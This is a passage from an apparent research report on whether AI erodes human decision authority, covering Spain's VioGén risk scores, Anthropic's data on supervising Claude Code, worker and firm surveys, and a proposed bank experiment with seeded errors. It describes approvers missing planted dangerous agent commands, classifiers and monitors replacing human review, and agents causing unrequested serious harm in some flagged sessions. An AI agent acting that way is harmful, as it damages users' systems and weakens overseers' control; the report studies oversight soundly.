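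None of this shows whether officers should have overruled more scores. Suppose an officer raises a woman's score, the police patrol her street, and her former husband stays away. The officer may have been right about the danger, or the man may never have intended to return. Eticas cites researchers who point out that leaving a control group of women without protection would be illegal and unethical. The ministry would at least need to publish what happened to women whose scores officers raised, and to women with the same original scores whose scores officers did not change.

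### Who gained authority from the score

Sanz Gallardo argues that the score becomes a concealed decision. Officers see a category such as "low risk" first and interpret the woman's account in light of it. The category also comes with predefined police measures, and a busy officer has little reason to depart from it. Eticas reports that in 2020 officers relied more on the system when the pandemic increased their workload, though it gives no figures. The reported increase fits both the checking model and Aghion and Tirole's account of overloaded bosses.

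But people in the ministry held much of the authority. They approved the questionnaire, and its developers chose the cut-off points between risk levels. Eticas reports that, for an earlier version, the developers wanted to miss few women in danger and to place most serious cases above medium risk, but also wanted the number of women at each level to match the resources available to protect them. The cut-off between low and medium risk, which fell between 21.8 and 21.9 points, therefore depended partly on how many patrols the police could provide.

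Central changes to the questionnaire may have affected more women than officers' overrides did. The share of active cases with the lowest rating fell from 68 percent in 2015 to 45 percent in 2021, while the share at medium risk or above rose from 5.8 to 12.9 percent. These figures come from Eticas's own table, although Eticas describes the distribution as stable. New questionnaires, changes in who came forward, or other causes could explain the shift. If revisions to the questionnaire caused even a quarter of the fall in the lowest rating, they would have changed about as many ratings as officers do by overruling one score in twenty.

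This resembles the bank where three managers set the policy for 10,000 clients and a model applied it. VioGén therefore fits the centralisation models at least as well as it fits an account in which authority passes to a machine. The figures start after the system was in place, so they do not establish that officers lost authority. Nobody recorded how freely officers judged risk before 2007, or how much their superiors already constrained them.

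The score may also affect later decisions. Judges can use it when they consider restraining orders, and Sanz Gallardo argues that their independence suffers if they cannot examine how the system calculated it. This would be a form of agenda control, since the score shapes the case before the judge sees it. The argument is plausible, but Sanz Gallardo offers no data on whether judges rule differently when they see a score.

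VioGén 2, the successor, took effect on 30 June 2025. According to Sanz Gallardo, it drops the "no risk" category, requires officers to collect more information about the woman's circumstances, and adds personal protection plans, partly to make the police response less dependent on the score. The 95 percent figure predates these changes and may no longer hold.

### Experienced users let the agent run

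VioGén produces one score at a time, whereas an AI agent can take hundreds of actions in an afternoon. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from late 2025 and early 2026 to study how people supervise Claude Code. By default, Claude Code at the time asked the user before each action, though users could choose to approve everything automatically. A "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops by itself or the user interrupts it.

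| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

For automatic approval, "newer" means fewer than 50 sessions and "experienced" means about 750. The first row fits the repeated-use models' prediction that people delegate more to an AI they find useful. The second row does not fit the idea that these people simply stop paying attention. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users no longer approve each step but instead watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

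That explanation is reasonable, but others also fit the figures. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more willing to delegate from the start. They may also give the agent longer tasks, and longer turns offer more chances to interrupt. Also, not every interruption is a correction. In 32 percent of cases users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, but in 17 percent they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories.

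The longest turns that agents worked alone (those at the 99.9th percentile) also grew, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The increase did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' trust and ambitions had an effect as well as the agent's ability.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate suggests staff had fewer mistakes to correct, but they may also have been checking less.

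When an agent works for 45 minutes without help, the user still holds the decision rights, because the user chose the task, can stop the work, and decides whether to keep the result. But the agent may gain some control over which options the user considers. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35 percent, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. The user makes the final choice, as the credit committee does when an AI drafts its proposals, but may not learn about an approach the agent left out. Anthropic's counts do not show how often users would have preferred an omitted approach.

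Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them. The share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks but only 67 percent for complex ones, perhaps because approving every step of a long task is impractical. Claude again made the classifications, and it assessed each action in isolation, so it would have missed any later review in the customer's own systems. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, so the results are a poor guide to banks.

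### What people miss when they approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, which suggests that approving a request doesn't always mean paying attention to it.

The checking model can explain the difference, because checking is worth less when errors are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and one plan in three is unsuitable. A user who puts the same effort into checking each will then find more than 300 times as many problems among the plans. A dangerous action may justify more checking because it can do far more damage than an unsuitable plan, but few users are likely to stay alert for something they almost never see.

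The 97 percent alone could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command (a seeded error). The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured, and nothing dangerous ran. Only 143 of them (13.6 percent) rejected the command. Their control over the agent's dangerous actions was about 0.14 by the measure of real authority suggested for the checking model, although each had the formal right to refuse.

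The testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The more obvious cause of the drop is fatigue or habit, both of which the checking model leaves out, but differences between testers with long sessions and the rest could also explain part of it.

Anthropic compared the testers with an automated classifier, which blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked six that it had allowed. If a block by either had been enough to stop a command, 943 would have been stopped, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

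The testers worked in a test environment, and people protecting their own files might read more carefully. A full comparison would also count how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, since a classifier that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the agent's quality alone explains the 97 percent approval rate.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those that used the classifier. This evidence is weaker because users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample included only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

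### When the vendor changes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier, which it calls auto mode, the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Claude Code now carries out most actions without asking, and the classifier blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at systems outside the user's own. This moves approval, one of the four steps of a decision, from the user to an AI.

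The experiments did not allow this kind of rule change. Users approved requests without reading them, and the vendor measured how little they caught and cited the result as a reason to stop asking for their approval. Head office could likewise stop requiring sign-off from officers who sign recommendations without reading them.

This does not yet erode an individual user's decision rights. Anyone can switch back to manual approval with a keystroke, and the agent goes back to asking for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier cannot approve some actions, such as sending confidential data outside the organisation, so a user who wants them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Many users had also given up the right to approve actions in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission checks,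 and for those users the classifier adds a check.

Others also gained some control. Anthropic decides what the classifier treats as dangerous, and a customer's administrators can add rules, set the default for everyone or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, a customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, since agents that stop less often can do more work. It says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 percent more code changes, but those customers chose to adopt it and may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic also limits the claim by still recommending that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

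### Does oversight wear people out?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents damages the abilities that supervision requires. When an agent produces more steps than its user can follow, the user starts approving them by habit and gradually loses both her skill and her understanding of the situation. The authors add that if a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work when training the system, a tired user's approvals will teach it to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which users will then scrutinise even less.

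Their position paper draws on other people's studies and contains no new override data. Anthropic's figures support one part of the argument, since the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. The rise in interruptions among experienced users counts against a simple version of the argument, in which people only become more passive. Testing the training loop would require evidence of how approvals changed a later model, which neither figure provides.

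The two also differ over the remedy. Mitchell and colleagues favour automated checks for matters that need no judgement, but only to supplement human review. They would combine these checks with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Anthropic instead used automated checks to replace most routine review. If a user's attention is scarce, both approaches could save it for decisions such as whether to accept a plan. Under auto mode, however, a user who never sees individual actions may know less about what the agent is doing when she needs to step in.

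Companies can also keep records of who answers for a system. At One New Zealand, the telecommunications company in MIT CISR's briefing, every agent must have a named business owner who is accountable for its results before it goes into use. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles financial accounts, but a finance specialist in the AI team developed it and looked after it from day to day with the engineers. A register of owners would show that the chief financial officer had formal responsibility. To identify who had real authority, an auditor would also need a log of who changed the agent's instructions, who stopped it and whose objections changed the result.

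Records of approvals and interruptions cannot settle the repeated-use models' claim that delegation weakens skill, which would require repeated tests with the system switched off. An experienced Claude Code user might interrupt more because she has become better at spotting errors, or because she has become worse at writing clear instructions and must correct the agent midway. Similarly, a record of a police officer accepting VioGén's scores for ten years does not show whether the officer can still judge danger without them.

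## Surveys of workers and firms

The figures on VioGén and Claude Code each cover a single system, whereas surveys cover people in every kind of job. One British series started long before today's AI, so it can show whether workers were already losing their say in decisions. But surveys measure reported authority, and people can report authority that they never use.

### Task discretion in Britain

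Task discretion is how much say workers report over what they do and how they do it. For Britain's Skills and Employment Survey, interviewers ask workers how much influence they personally have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them, and the quality standards they work to. Answers run from "a great deal" (4) to "not much at all" (1). A worker has high discretion if her average score rounds to 4.

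Gallie, Felstead and colleagues report in *What is Happening to Participation at Work* that the share of employees with high discretion fell from 44 percent in 2012 to 34 percent in 2024. In the latest round, interviewers questioned 2,824 workers at home, mostly in 2024. Only 32 percent of those selected took part, but a ten-point fall is too large to be chance in samples of this size.

The figure does not measure how much discretion each worker lost. A loan officer who answers "a great deal" three times and "a fair amount" once averages 3.75 and counts as having high discretion. If two of her "a great deal" answers change to "a fair amount", she averages 3.25 and drops out of the high-discretion group, although she still has at least a fair amount of say over all four items.

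Workers' discretion was falling long before generative AI. It dropped sharply between 1992 and 2001, held steady until 2012, and dropped again by 2017. It had fallen further by 2024, but nobody ran the survey in between, so the latest fall could have happened at any point in those seven years, which also included Brexit and the pandemic.

Respondents to the 2024 survey also said whether their job involved "using software that has artificial intelligence", a term the questionnaire did not define. *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption*, by Henseke, Davies and colleagues, reports that the share who said yes rose from 15 percent in the third quarter of 2023 to 24 percent in the second quarter of 2024. These figures combine the home interviews with 2,069 online ones. Most of the online interviews took place in 2023 and most of the home interviews in 2024, so the change of method may account for part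 of the rise.

AI use does not easily explain the fall in discretion, because too few workers used AI and most of those who did were not in the jobs where it fell most. For AI use alone to have lowered the national figure by five points, about one user in five would have had to lose high discretion. Nearly half of the best-paid tenth of workers used AI, and men used it more than women, whereas discretion fell most among women and in associate professional, caring and sales jobs. But AI may still direct the work of people who do not use it, for example when software plans a carer's visits.

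Another result is more consistent with an effect of AI. Interviewers also asked employees how much say they had in wider decisions that affected how they did their jobs. Between 2017 and 2024, this influence fell most among higher-skilled workers, who use AI the most. Other changes in professional work over those years could also have caused this pattern.

The survey covers both AI use and discretion, so researchers could compare the discretion of AI users and non-users in the same occupation and pay band. Henseke and colleagues break down AI use by pay, occupation and working practices, but not by discretion. The comparison would need to account for work pressure, because AI users more often work at high speed to tight deadlines, which could reduce their discretion whether or not they used AI.

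The survey is also relevant to the incentive models' assumption that people try harder when they have authority. Of the employees with high discretion, 42 percent strongly agreed that they would work harder to help their organisation succeed, compared with 23 percent of the rest. Gallie and colleagues note that such differences do not prove causation, and employers may give more freedom to workers who are already keen.

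### The European survey

The *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, from Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working life, is based on face-to-face interviews of about 45 minutes each with over 36,600 workers in 35 countries. One of its seven measures of job quality combines skills and discretion.

From the same survey, Eurofound reports that workers who use generative AI tend to have less monotonous work and are more likely to assess the quality of their own work, particularly if they are professionals or managers. These differences don't necessarily mean that they have more control. An officer who used to write credit assessments and now reviews the AI's drafts could truthfully say that she assesses the quality of her work, even if she rarely finds a mistake. The result is also an association at one point in time, and employers may have given AI first to people whose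 jobs were already varied.

### How much involvement workers want

Losing the right to make a decision may matter less to workers who are glad to give it up. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,500 workers in the United States about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, Prolific and Upwork between January and May 2025. Participants rated only tasks they knew from their own work.

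For 46 percent of the tasks, workers leaned towards letting an AI do the whole task if it could. The most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. Opinions differed widely between sectors. In arts, design and media, workers leaned that way for only 17 percent of tasks.

Shao and colleagues then asked how much collaboration between the worker and the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively". They recorded the answers on their Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1, where the AI handles the task alone, to H5, where it needs continuous human involvement. H3, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only occupation that mostly chose H5.

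Fifty-two AI experts rated how much human involvement the technology required for the same tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5 percent of tasks, the same level for 26.9 percent, and a lower level for the remaining quarter.

Shao and colleagues treat these ratings as the level of agency that workers desire, but the question is about what a task needs. A loan officer might think that the AI could assess a loan well without her and still want to make the decision herself. The lowest answer, "no collaboration needed", is also ambiguous. Someone who wants to keep the AI out of her work might choose it, and she would then be counted among those happy to let the AI work alone.

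Each task received at most about eight ratings on average, so the results for any single task are rough. The experts also judged the AI of early 2025. As systems improve, they will require less human involvement in many tasks, and the gap between the involvement they require and the level workers choose may grow. The study does not measure who makes decisions at present, but repeating it with questions about actual authority would help separate unwelcome losses of authority from welcome ones.

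### Managers who use algorithms

Managers can gain from software that reduces their workers' discretion. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States. The managers reported whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers, including software that allocates work schedules or sets targets.

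In the United States, 90 percent of the managers worked at firms that used at least one such tool, compared with 79 percent in the four European countries and 40 percent in Japan. These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. Many of the tools involve no AI, and a firm counts as a user even if it only has software that records working time.

Of the managers who commented on their own decisions, 60 percent said the tools had improved those decisions. The OECD attributes this to more information, greater speed and more autonomy to decide. Yet 27 percent of users said they could not follow the logic of the tools' decisions or recommendations, and 28 percent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong one. A manager who feels freer to decide but cannot follow the reasoning behind a recommendation may have little more control than before. The published totals do not show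 how many managers reported both greater autonomy and difficulty following the tools' logic.

The survey also leaves out the workers' side. If scheduling software lets a branch manager assign clients in a minute, she may report more autonomy, while the loan officers who used to divide the clients among themselves have lost theirs. Almost two thirds of the firms consulted workers or their representatives about the tools, but consultation need not give workers any influence. In the British survey, 74 percent of employees said their employer held meetings where they could express their views, but only 28 percent thought they had much influence over decisions affecting their work.

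### Where plants make their decisions

The test that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig propose for AI already exists for predictive analytics, an earlier technology that uses past data to forecast things like demand, defects and staffing needs. In *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority*, Labro, Lang and Omartian (2023) studied more than 25,000 American manufacturing plants using confidential US Census Bureau data for 2010 and 2015.

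The survey data include how much authority each plant had over hiring, promotions and pay; advertising, prices and new products; and capital spending. Plants that used more predictive analytics had less authority and spent less on managers' pay. According to the Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, a University of North Carolina account of the research, the pattern appeared in both marketing and staffing decisions. Labro attributes it to analytics data replacing knowledge that only the plant manager used to have. This is the mechanism in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model.

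Labro and colleagues found that bonuses, promotions and dismissals depended more closely on measured performance in plants with less authority. A plant manager could therefore lose control over prices and staffing while her job came to depend more on the plant's figures. The researchers had expected these plants to rely less on performance pay, since their managers controlled less of the result.

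The study shows an association between predictive analytics and lower delegation. A headquarters that wanted more control may have bought analytics to get it. Professionally managed firms also used the technology more than family firms did, and they might have centralised anyway. An early version of the study, *Predictive Analytics and Organizational Architecture*, also linked lower delegation to headquarters' control over which data the plants gathered. If that link holds, the effect may depend more on who chooses the data than on the forecasts.

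Other surveys of firms show that whether employees have more or less autonomy depends on the technology. Bloom and colleagues tested their theory, which separates easier access to knowledge from easier communication, on American and European manufacturers. Plant managers had more autonomy where the firm used enterprise resource planning, software that gives them data on their own operations. Production workers had more where they used computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less in firms with internal data networks. In an earlier version, Bloom and colleagues also used differences in telecommunication costs between countries, which came from regulation rather than firms' choices. The pattern held, which makes it less likely that firms had just bought technology that suited their existing structure.

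By this reasoning, predictive analytics affected American plants much as a communication technology would, because it turned local knowledge into numbers that headquarters could read. The same credit model could shift a bank's lending decisions towards loan officers or towards head office, depending on whether its forecasts went to the loan officers or only to head office.

Evidence from the last two years is limited and points the other way. Lehmann (2026), in *HR analytics*, found that Swiss organisations that analyse data about their staff gave lower levels more say over both operational and strategic decisions than similar organisations did. One possible reason is that such data make employees' behaviour easier to observe, which makes it less risky to trust them with decisions. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, better monitoring reduces the agency costs of delegation.

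Lehmann used a "doubly robust" estimate, which combines two ways of adjusting for differences between users and non-users and is correct if either adjustment is right. Neither adjustment can correct for unmeasured factors, such as a chief executive's liking for both data and delegation. The Swiss and American results may both be sound, since the countries and the technologies differ. But neither study examined assistants that draft decisions, so they are weak evidence about what a bank would do after giving every officer a language model.

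### What the questions miss

None of the four British questions concerns who decides a case. If head office transferred decisions on all loans under €10,000 to the AI, a loan officer might still choose the order of her tasks, her pace and her methods, and so give the same survey answers as before. Another officer might have a tightly scripted day but decide every loan on her own judgement. Task discretion therefore differs from a decision right, though people who lose one may often lose the other.

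A credit officer may report more autonomy as her real authority shrinks. If the AI writes the credit assessments and her manager stops monitoring her closely, she can plan her day more freely while accepting nearly every recommendation. Answers also depend on expectations, since someone who learned the job with an AI may think that choosing among its three proposals is "a great deal" of influence because she has never done anything else.

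The questions about plants have a similar weakness, because they mostly measure formal authority, or what the respondent believes it to be. A plant manager who has the right to set prices but always copies headquarters' forecast would count as having authority over prices.

Surveys of workers also leave out the people whose jobs have gone. Suppose 40 of a bank's 100 officers have high discretion, and the bank replaces 30 of the other 60 with AI. The share with high discretion rises from 40 to 57 percent, although no officer has gained discretion. If the bank instead replaces 30 of the officers with high discretion, the share falls to 14 percent, even if the remaining officers work as before. This may matter in practice, because the American plants with more analytics spent less on managers' pay, and a survey of the remaining managers would have missed that.

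### Four questions for a better survey

A survey could come closer to measuring erosion by asking about one class of decisions at a time. The interviewer would first name the class, for example "decisions on business loans of up to €50,000", and then ask these four questions.

| What it measures | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right to decide | Under your employer's rules, who gives the final yes or no? | I do; I do, jointly with others; my manager or another department; a computer system; I don't know |
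| Use of the right | Think of the last ten of these decisions in which a computer system gave you a recommendation. In how many did you check the evidence yourself before deciding? | 0 to 10 |
| Ability to decide unaided | If that system were unavailable for a month, how many out of ten such decisions could you make properly and on time? | 0 to 10 |
| Control over the options | When did you last choose an option that the system had not suggested? | In the past month; in the past year; longer ago; never, but I could; never, and I can't |

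Two officers may both answer "I do" to the first question and check one case in ten, but differ in how many cases they could decide unaided. An officer who could decide nine in ten has stopped using her right to decide, whereas one who could decide only two in ten may no longer be able to use it. The usual questions on task discretion would not distinguish them.

People are likely to give flattering answers to the second question, since few like to admit that they sign things unread. The interviewer could first mention that many people have no time to check every case, and the bank could compare the answers with its records of which documents officers opened. Answers about ability are even less reliable. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment were overconfident in what they knew, and an officer who has not worked alone for years has had no chance to find out how much she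 has forgotten.

The worrying answer to the fourth question is "never, and I can't". If an officer could choose another option but never does, the system may already be suggesting the best one. She can't report an option that neither she nor the system thought of, so someone would also have to review a few cases independently.

Surveyors would need to ask the same people the same questions each year, because a single round cannot show a lasting fall in decision rights. They should also interview people who have recently left, and ask the employer how many staff could make the final decision a year ago and how many can now.

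## How to design a test of the models

Surveys can show that officers have less say than before, but most of the models predict some decline. To tell the models apart, a bank has to look for results that only one family of them predicts.

| Family | Critical assumption | Prediction the others do not share | Data needed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | Control depends on who can settle a decision and which options they see | Shortlists and voting orders change results in the way members' own rankings imply | Members' rankings; randomly varied options and orders | Results stay the same where the rankings imply a change |
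| Incentive | People work less when someone may overrule them | Officers search less when only head office receives the AI's findings | Random variation in who receives the findings; a record of what officers find | Officers search at least as hard |
| Checking | People weigh the effort of checking against the errors they expect to find | Checking recovers at once when it becomes easier or better paid | Seeded errors; randomly varied rewards | Checking responds neither to rewards nor to the AI's error rate |
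| Repeated use | Unused skill fades, and people delegate more to an AI that outperforms them | Among equally skilled officers, those who delegate more at first later do worse alone | Randomly delayed access; repeated tests without AI | Early reliance makes no difference to later skill |
| Centralisation | AI makes knowledge easier to move or lets head office process more of it | Other people gain the authority that officers lose, and their policy determines the loan terms | Records of who sets terms; old applications rerun under other policies and models | Officers lose authority and no other person gains it |

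More than one family of models can apply to the same bank. Officers might check less because errors are rare, and also lose skill because they check less, so a study has to measure both effects.

### Why a falling override rate proves little

Most banks could already calculate an override rate. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks organisations in its *Human review* guidance to log each override and the reasons for it.

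Suppose overrides fall from 60 to 24 in 1,000 loan decisions, and every override corrects a real error. At least two explanations fit.

| | AI errors | Errors caught | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 60% | 40 |
| After, if the AI improved | 40 | 24 | 60% | 16 |
| After, if officers catch less | 100 | 24 | 24% | 76 |

The bank's log contains 24 overrides either way. Reading the officers' reasons would not help much, because officers give reasons only for the errors they noticed.

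The override rate also does not settle whether a decision is solely automated in law. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the regulator was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. The law may then treat their decisions as solely automated. A bank whose officers nearly always agree with a good AI therefore needs other evidence that they are reviewing its work.

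### Seeded errors

The bank can tell the two explanations apart by seeding the AI's output with errors, like the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. Because the bank knows how many errors it placed, it can calculate the share that officers catch. The ICO suggests a related exercise, "mystery shopping", which uses deliberately misleading information to check that reviewers' input is meaningful.

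To compare two catch rates p and q, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the bank needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

seeded errors in each group. Telling 60 percent from 24 percent takes about 26 per group, but telling 60 percent from 50 percent takes about 385. A bank could therefore detect a collapse in checking within weeks, while a modest decline might take months to establish.

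The formula treats every seeded error as independent, but ten errors given to one careless officer carry less information than ten given to ten officers. If each officer receives ten and the results for the same officer have a correlation of 0.1, the bank needs 1.9 times as many seeded errors, or about 732 per group for the smaller difference. Giving each officer only a few is better. It also helps keep the seeding from changing the checking behaviour being measured, since officers have more reason to check when errors are common.

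Researchers can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors nobody noticed. If officers catch 60 percent of seeded errors and override 24 real ones, the AI probably made about 40 real errors, and officers missed about 16. This estimate works only if seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If officers catch only 40 percent of real errors, the AI made about 60 and officers missed about 36.

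Realistic errors are hard to make, and they should include omissions as well as wrong figures. For example, a bank could remove a second mortgage from the AI's summary. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best single system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information. People may not miss the same errors as AI reviewers. Litvak also did not measure false positives, which the bank would need to count.

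*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured how an AI reviewer's catch rate depends on effort. The experiment placed wrong figures in financial drafts, such as transposed digits or a number from the wrong period, and limited how many lines of the accounts the reviewer could look up. With one lookup the reviewer caught about a third of the errors, and with nine it caught all of them. A bank could run the same experiment on its officers, using practice files and limiting how many documents each officer may open. It could then measure the checking model's detection function, φ(s), which Huang and colleagues had to assume.

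The bank also has to seed errors before any automated filter removes files from the officers' view. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work a week, of which staff review about 50. Staff can't catch errors in transcripts they never see. The same problem arises when the AI screens out weak loan applications. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring process in which a manager weighs up the successful candidate's profile but merely clicks through the rejection of another candidate who had a low score. The bank's seeded errors should therefore include good applicants who have been given wrongly low scores.

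### A precedent in Colombia

Seeded errors measure how much officers catch. To find out why they catch that much, the bank has to vary the conditions they work under. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical work on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, which is a good reason to run this test in a working bank.

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports such an experiment at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to very small businesses. Its credit committees included the loan officer and her branch manager. When a committee could not decide, it sent the application to a regional manager or sent the officer out for more information. For four months in eight branches, a research assistant randomly assigned each application to one of three groups as the committee began to discuss it. In the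 first group, the committee saw no credit score. In the second, it saw the score at the start. In the third, it had to record a provisional decision first, knowing that it would then see the score.

Without a score, committees reached a decision on 89 percent of applications. Scores raised that figure by 4.6 percentage points, and referrals to regional managers fell by about half. When committees made a provisional decision before seeing the score, three quarters of the improvement came at that stage, and they almost never changed their decision afterwards. The score therefore affected them mainly because they expected to see it.

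This result does not refute the incentive models, even though committees spent more time on applications when they knew that a supervisor would have better information. Aghion and Tirole's prediction is about the search for options that nobody has found yet, but the score summarised facts the officers had already collected. The score could also make a hesitant committee look bad or give it cover for a difficult decision. A test of the prediction should vary who receives the AI's findings on new lending schemes, and count the schemes that officers find themselves.

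The experiment also counts against a simple version of centralisation, because the score kept decisions with the committees. But this was a statistical score from 2010, and a system that drafts the whole assessment could have a different effect.

### A study in the bank

Suppose the bank has 100 loan officers in 20 branches and is about to introduce an AI adviser. A study could run as follows.

| Months | What the bank does |
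|---|---|
| 1–3 | Every branch works without AI, and all officers assess a common set of old files |
| 4–18 | Four more branches, drawn by lot, receive the AI every three months |
| 4–24 | On random samples, the bank records officers' own judgements, varies the options, seeds errors and withholds the AI |
| 25–30 | Half the branches return to human decisions |

Introducing the AI in stages lets the bank compare, in any quarter up to month 15, branches that have it with branches still waiting for it. A recession or a change in interest rates affects both groups. Once every branch has the AI, the earliest group has a year more experience with it than the last, which helps to show whether skill fades with use. With only twenty branches, the bank can distinguish only fairly large differences from chance.

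On a random sample of files, the officer records her own judgement by entering her decision before the AI's recommendation appears. Boudreaux told RAND that he similarly lays out his own ideas before he asks a model anything, because he worries that he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him.

These records make it possible to measure the share of decisions that human judgement changed:

share changed = decisions that differ from the AI's recommendation because a person judged otherwise ÷ all decisions of that class

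Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications. The AI decides 400 alone, and officers decide the other 600. On 200 of those 600, officers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. They disagree with the AI on 50 and keep their view on 10, so their judgement changes 5 percent of these 200 decisions. On the officers' remaining 400 applications, they see the recommendation first and overrule it 8 times, or 2 percent.

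The 2 percent override rate is the better guide to ordinary work, because writing a view down probably makes people more willing to defend it. Applied to all 600 files, it comes to 12 decisions, or 1.2 percent of the 1,000. The recorded files indicate that officers would have disagreed with the AI on a quarter of files, which the override rate alone cannot show. They overruled it on only 2 percent, so at most 8 percent of their potential disagreements affected the result. To find out whether the officers or the AI were right, the bank would need repayment data or an expert review.

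For loan amounts, the bank can estimate Dixon's weight α from the officer's first figure, the AI's figure and the final loan. The officer writes her first figure before seeing the AI's, so the AI's figure cannot have influenced it.

To test how much the AI's shortlist determines decisions, the bank can have the AI's paper include an option it would normally leave out in a random half of the credit committee's cases. If the committee chooses the added option in 10 of 50 such cases, the usual shortlist would have determined the result in about a fifth of them. Adding options is safer than removing them because no client loses a good one. The bank can also have members rank the options privately and then vary the order of the votes. The voting models predict which cases should then end differently.

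Each month, officers decide a few randomly chosen files without an AI recommendation, and for one week each quarter the branch works with no AI at all. The files measure the officers' skill, while the week shows whether the branch can keep up with its work. Twenty files per officer are enough to track the average accuracy of 100 officers, but they give only a rough estimate for any one officer. An officer whose true accuracy is 75 percent could easily score from 55 to 95 percent.

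The repeated-use model makes predictions about individuals. Huang and Vishnoi estimate skill as 1 minus the square root of the average loss on unaided files, so a loss of 0.09 means a skill of 0.70. The learner in their invented data starts by delegating 20 percent. The estimated boundary for her at that skill is below 10 percent, so they predict that she will delegate more and lose skill. The bank should fit the model to the first year's data and publish the predictions for each officer before it looks at the second year's data. A model fitted to all the data at once could look accurate without predicting anything.

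To distinguish lost skill from a lack of effort, the bank could pay a random half of officers for every seeded error they catch during one week. If their catch rate rises from 24 to 60 percent, they had stopped checking. If they read for longer and still catch 24 percent, they may no longer know what to look for.

Twice a year, officers answer the four survey questions proposed earlier, and a code links each officer's answers to their results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) shows why the link is necessary. People who checked an AI agent's work through a new interface found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate, so a survey alone would have recorded an improvement in oversight.

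### Coalitions from committee records

An analyst can list the ten all-human minimal coalitions from the voting rule and votes recorded in the credit committee's minutes. To capture real authority, the analyst also has to find out which members simply follow the AI.

A member may agree with the AI for good reasons of her own, so agreement alone does not show that she defers to it. The analyst needs cases in which the view she recorded before the meeting differed from the AI's recommendation. Suppose each member had 30 such loans. A and B then voted with the AI on 29 and 28 of them, while C, D and E did so on about five each. If the analyst counts A and B as AI votes, only one of the ten minimal coalitions, that of C, D and E, is independent of the AI.

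The cut-off for counting someone as a follower is arbitrary, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with several cut-offs. The minutes should also record who proposed each option, because an AI with the sole right to draft proposals belongs to every coalition that could change a policy. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking who is in each coalition over time. The analyst should therefore repeat the count each quarter, separately for each class of decision, since a committee may follow the AI on farm loans but ignore it on hotels.

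### What could distort the results

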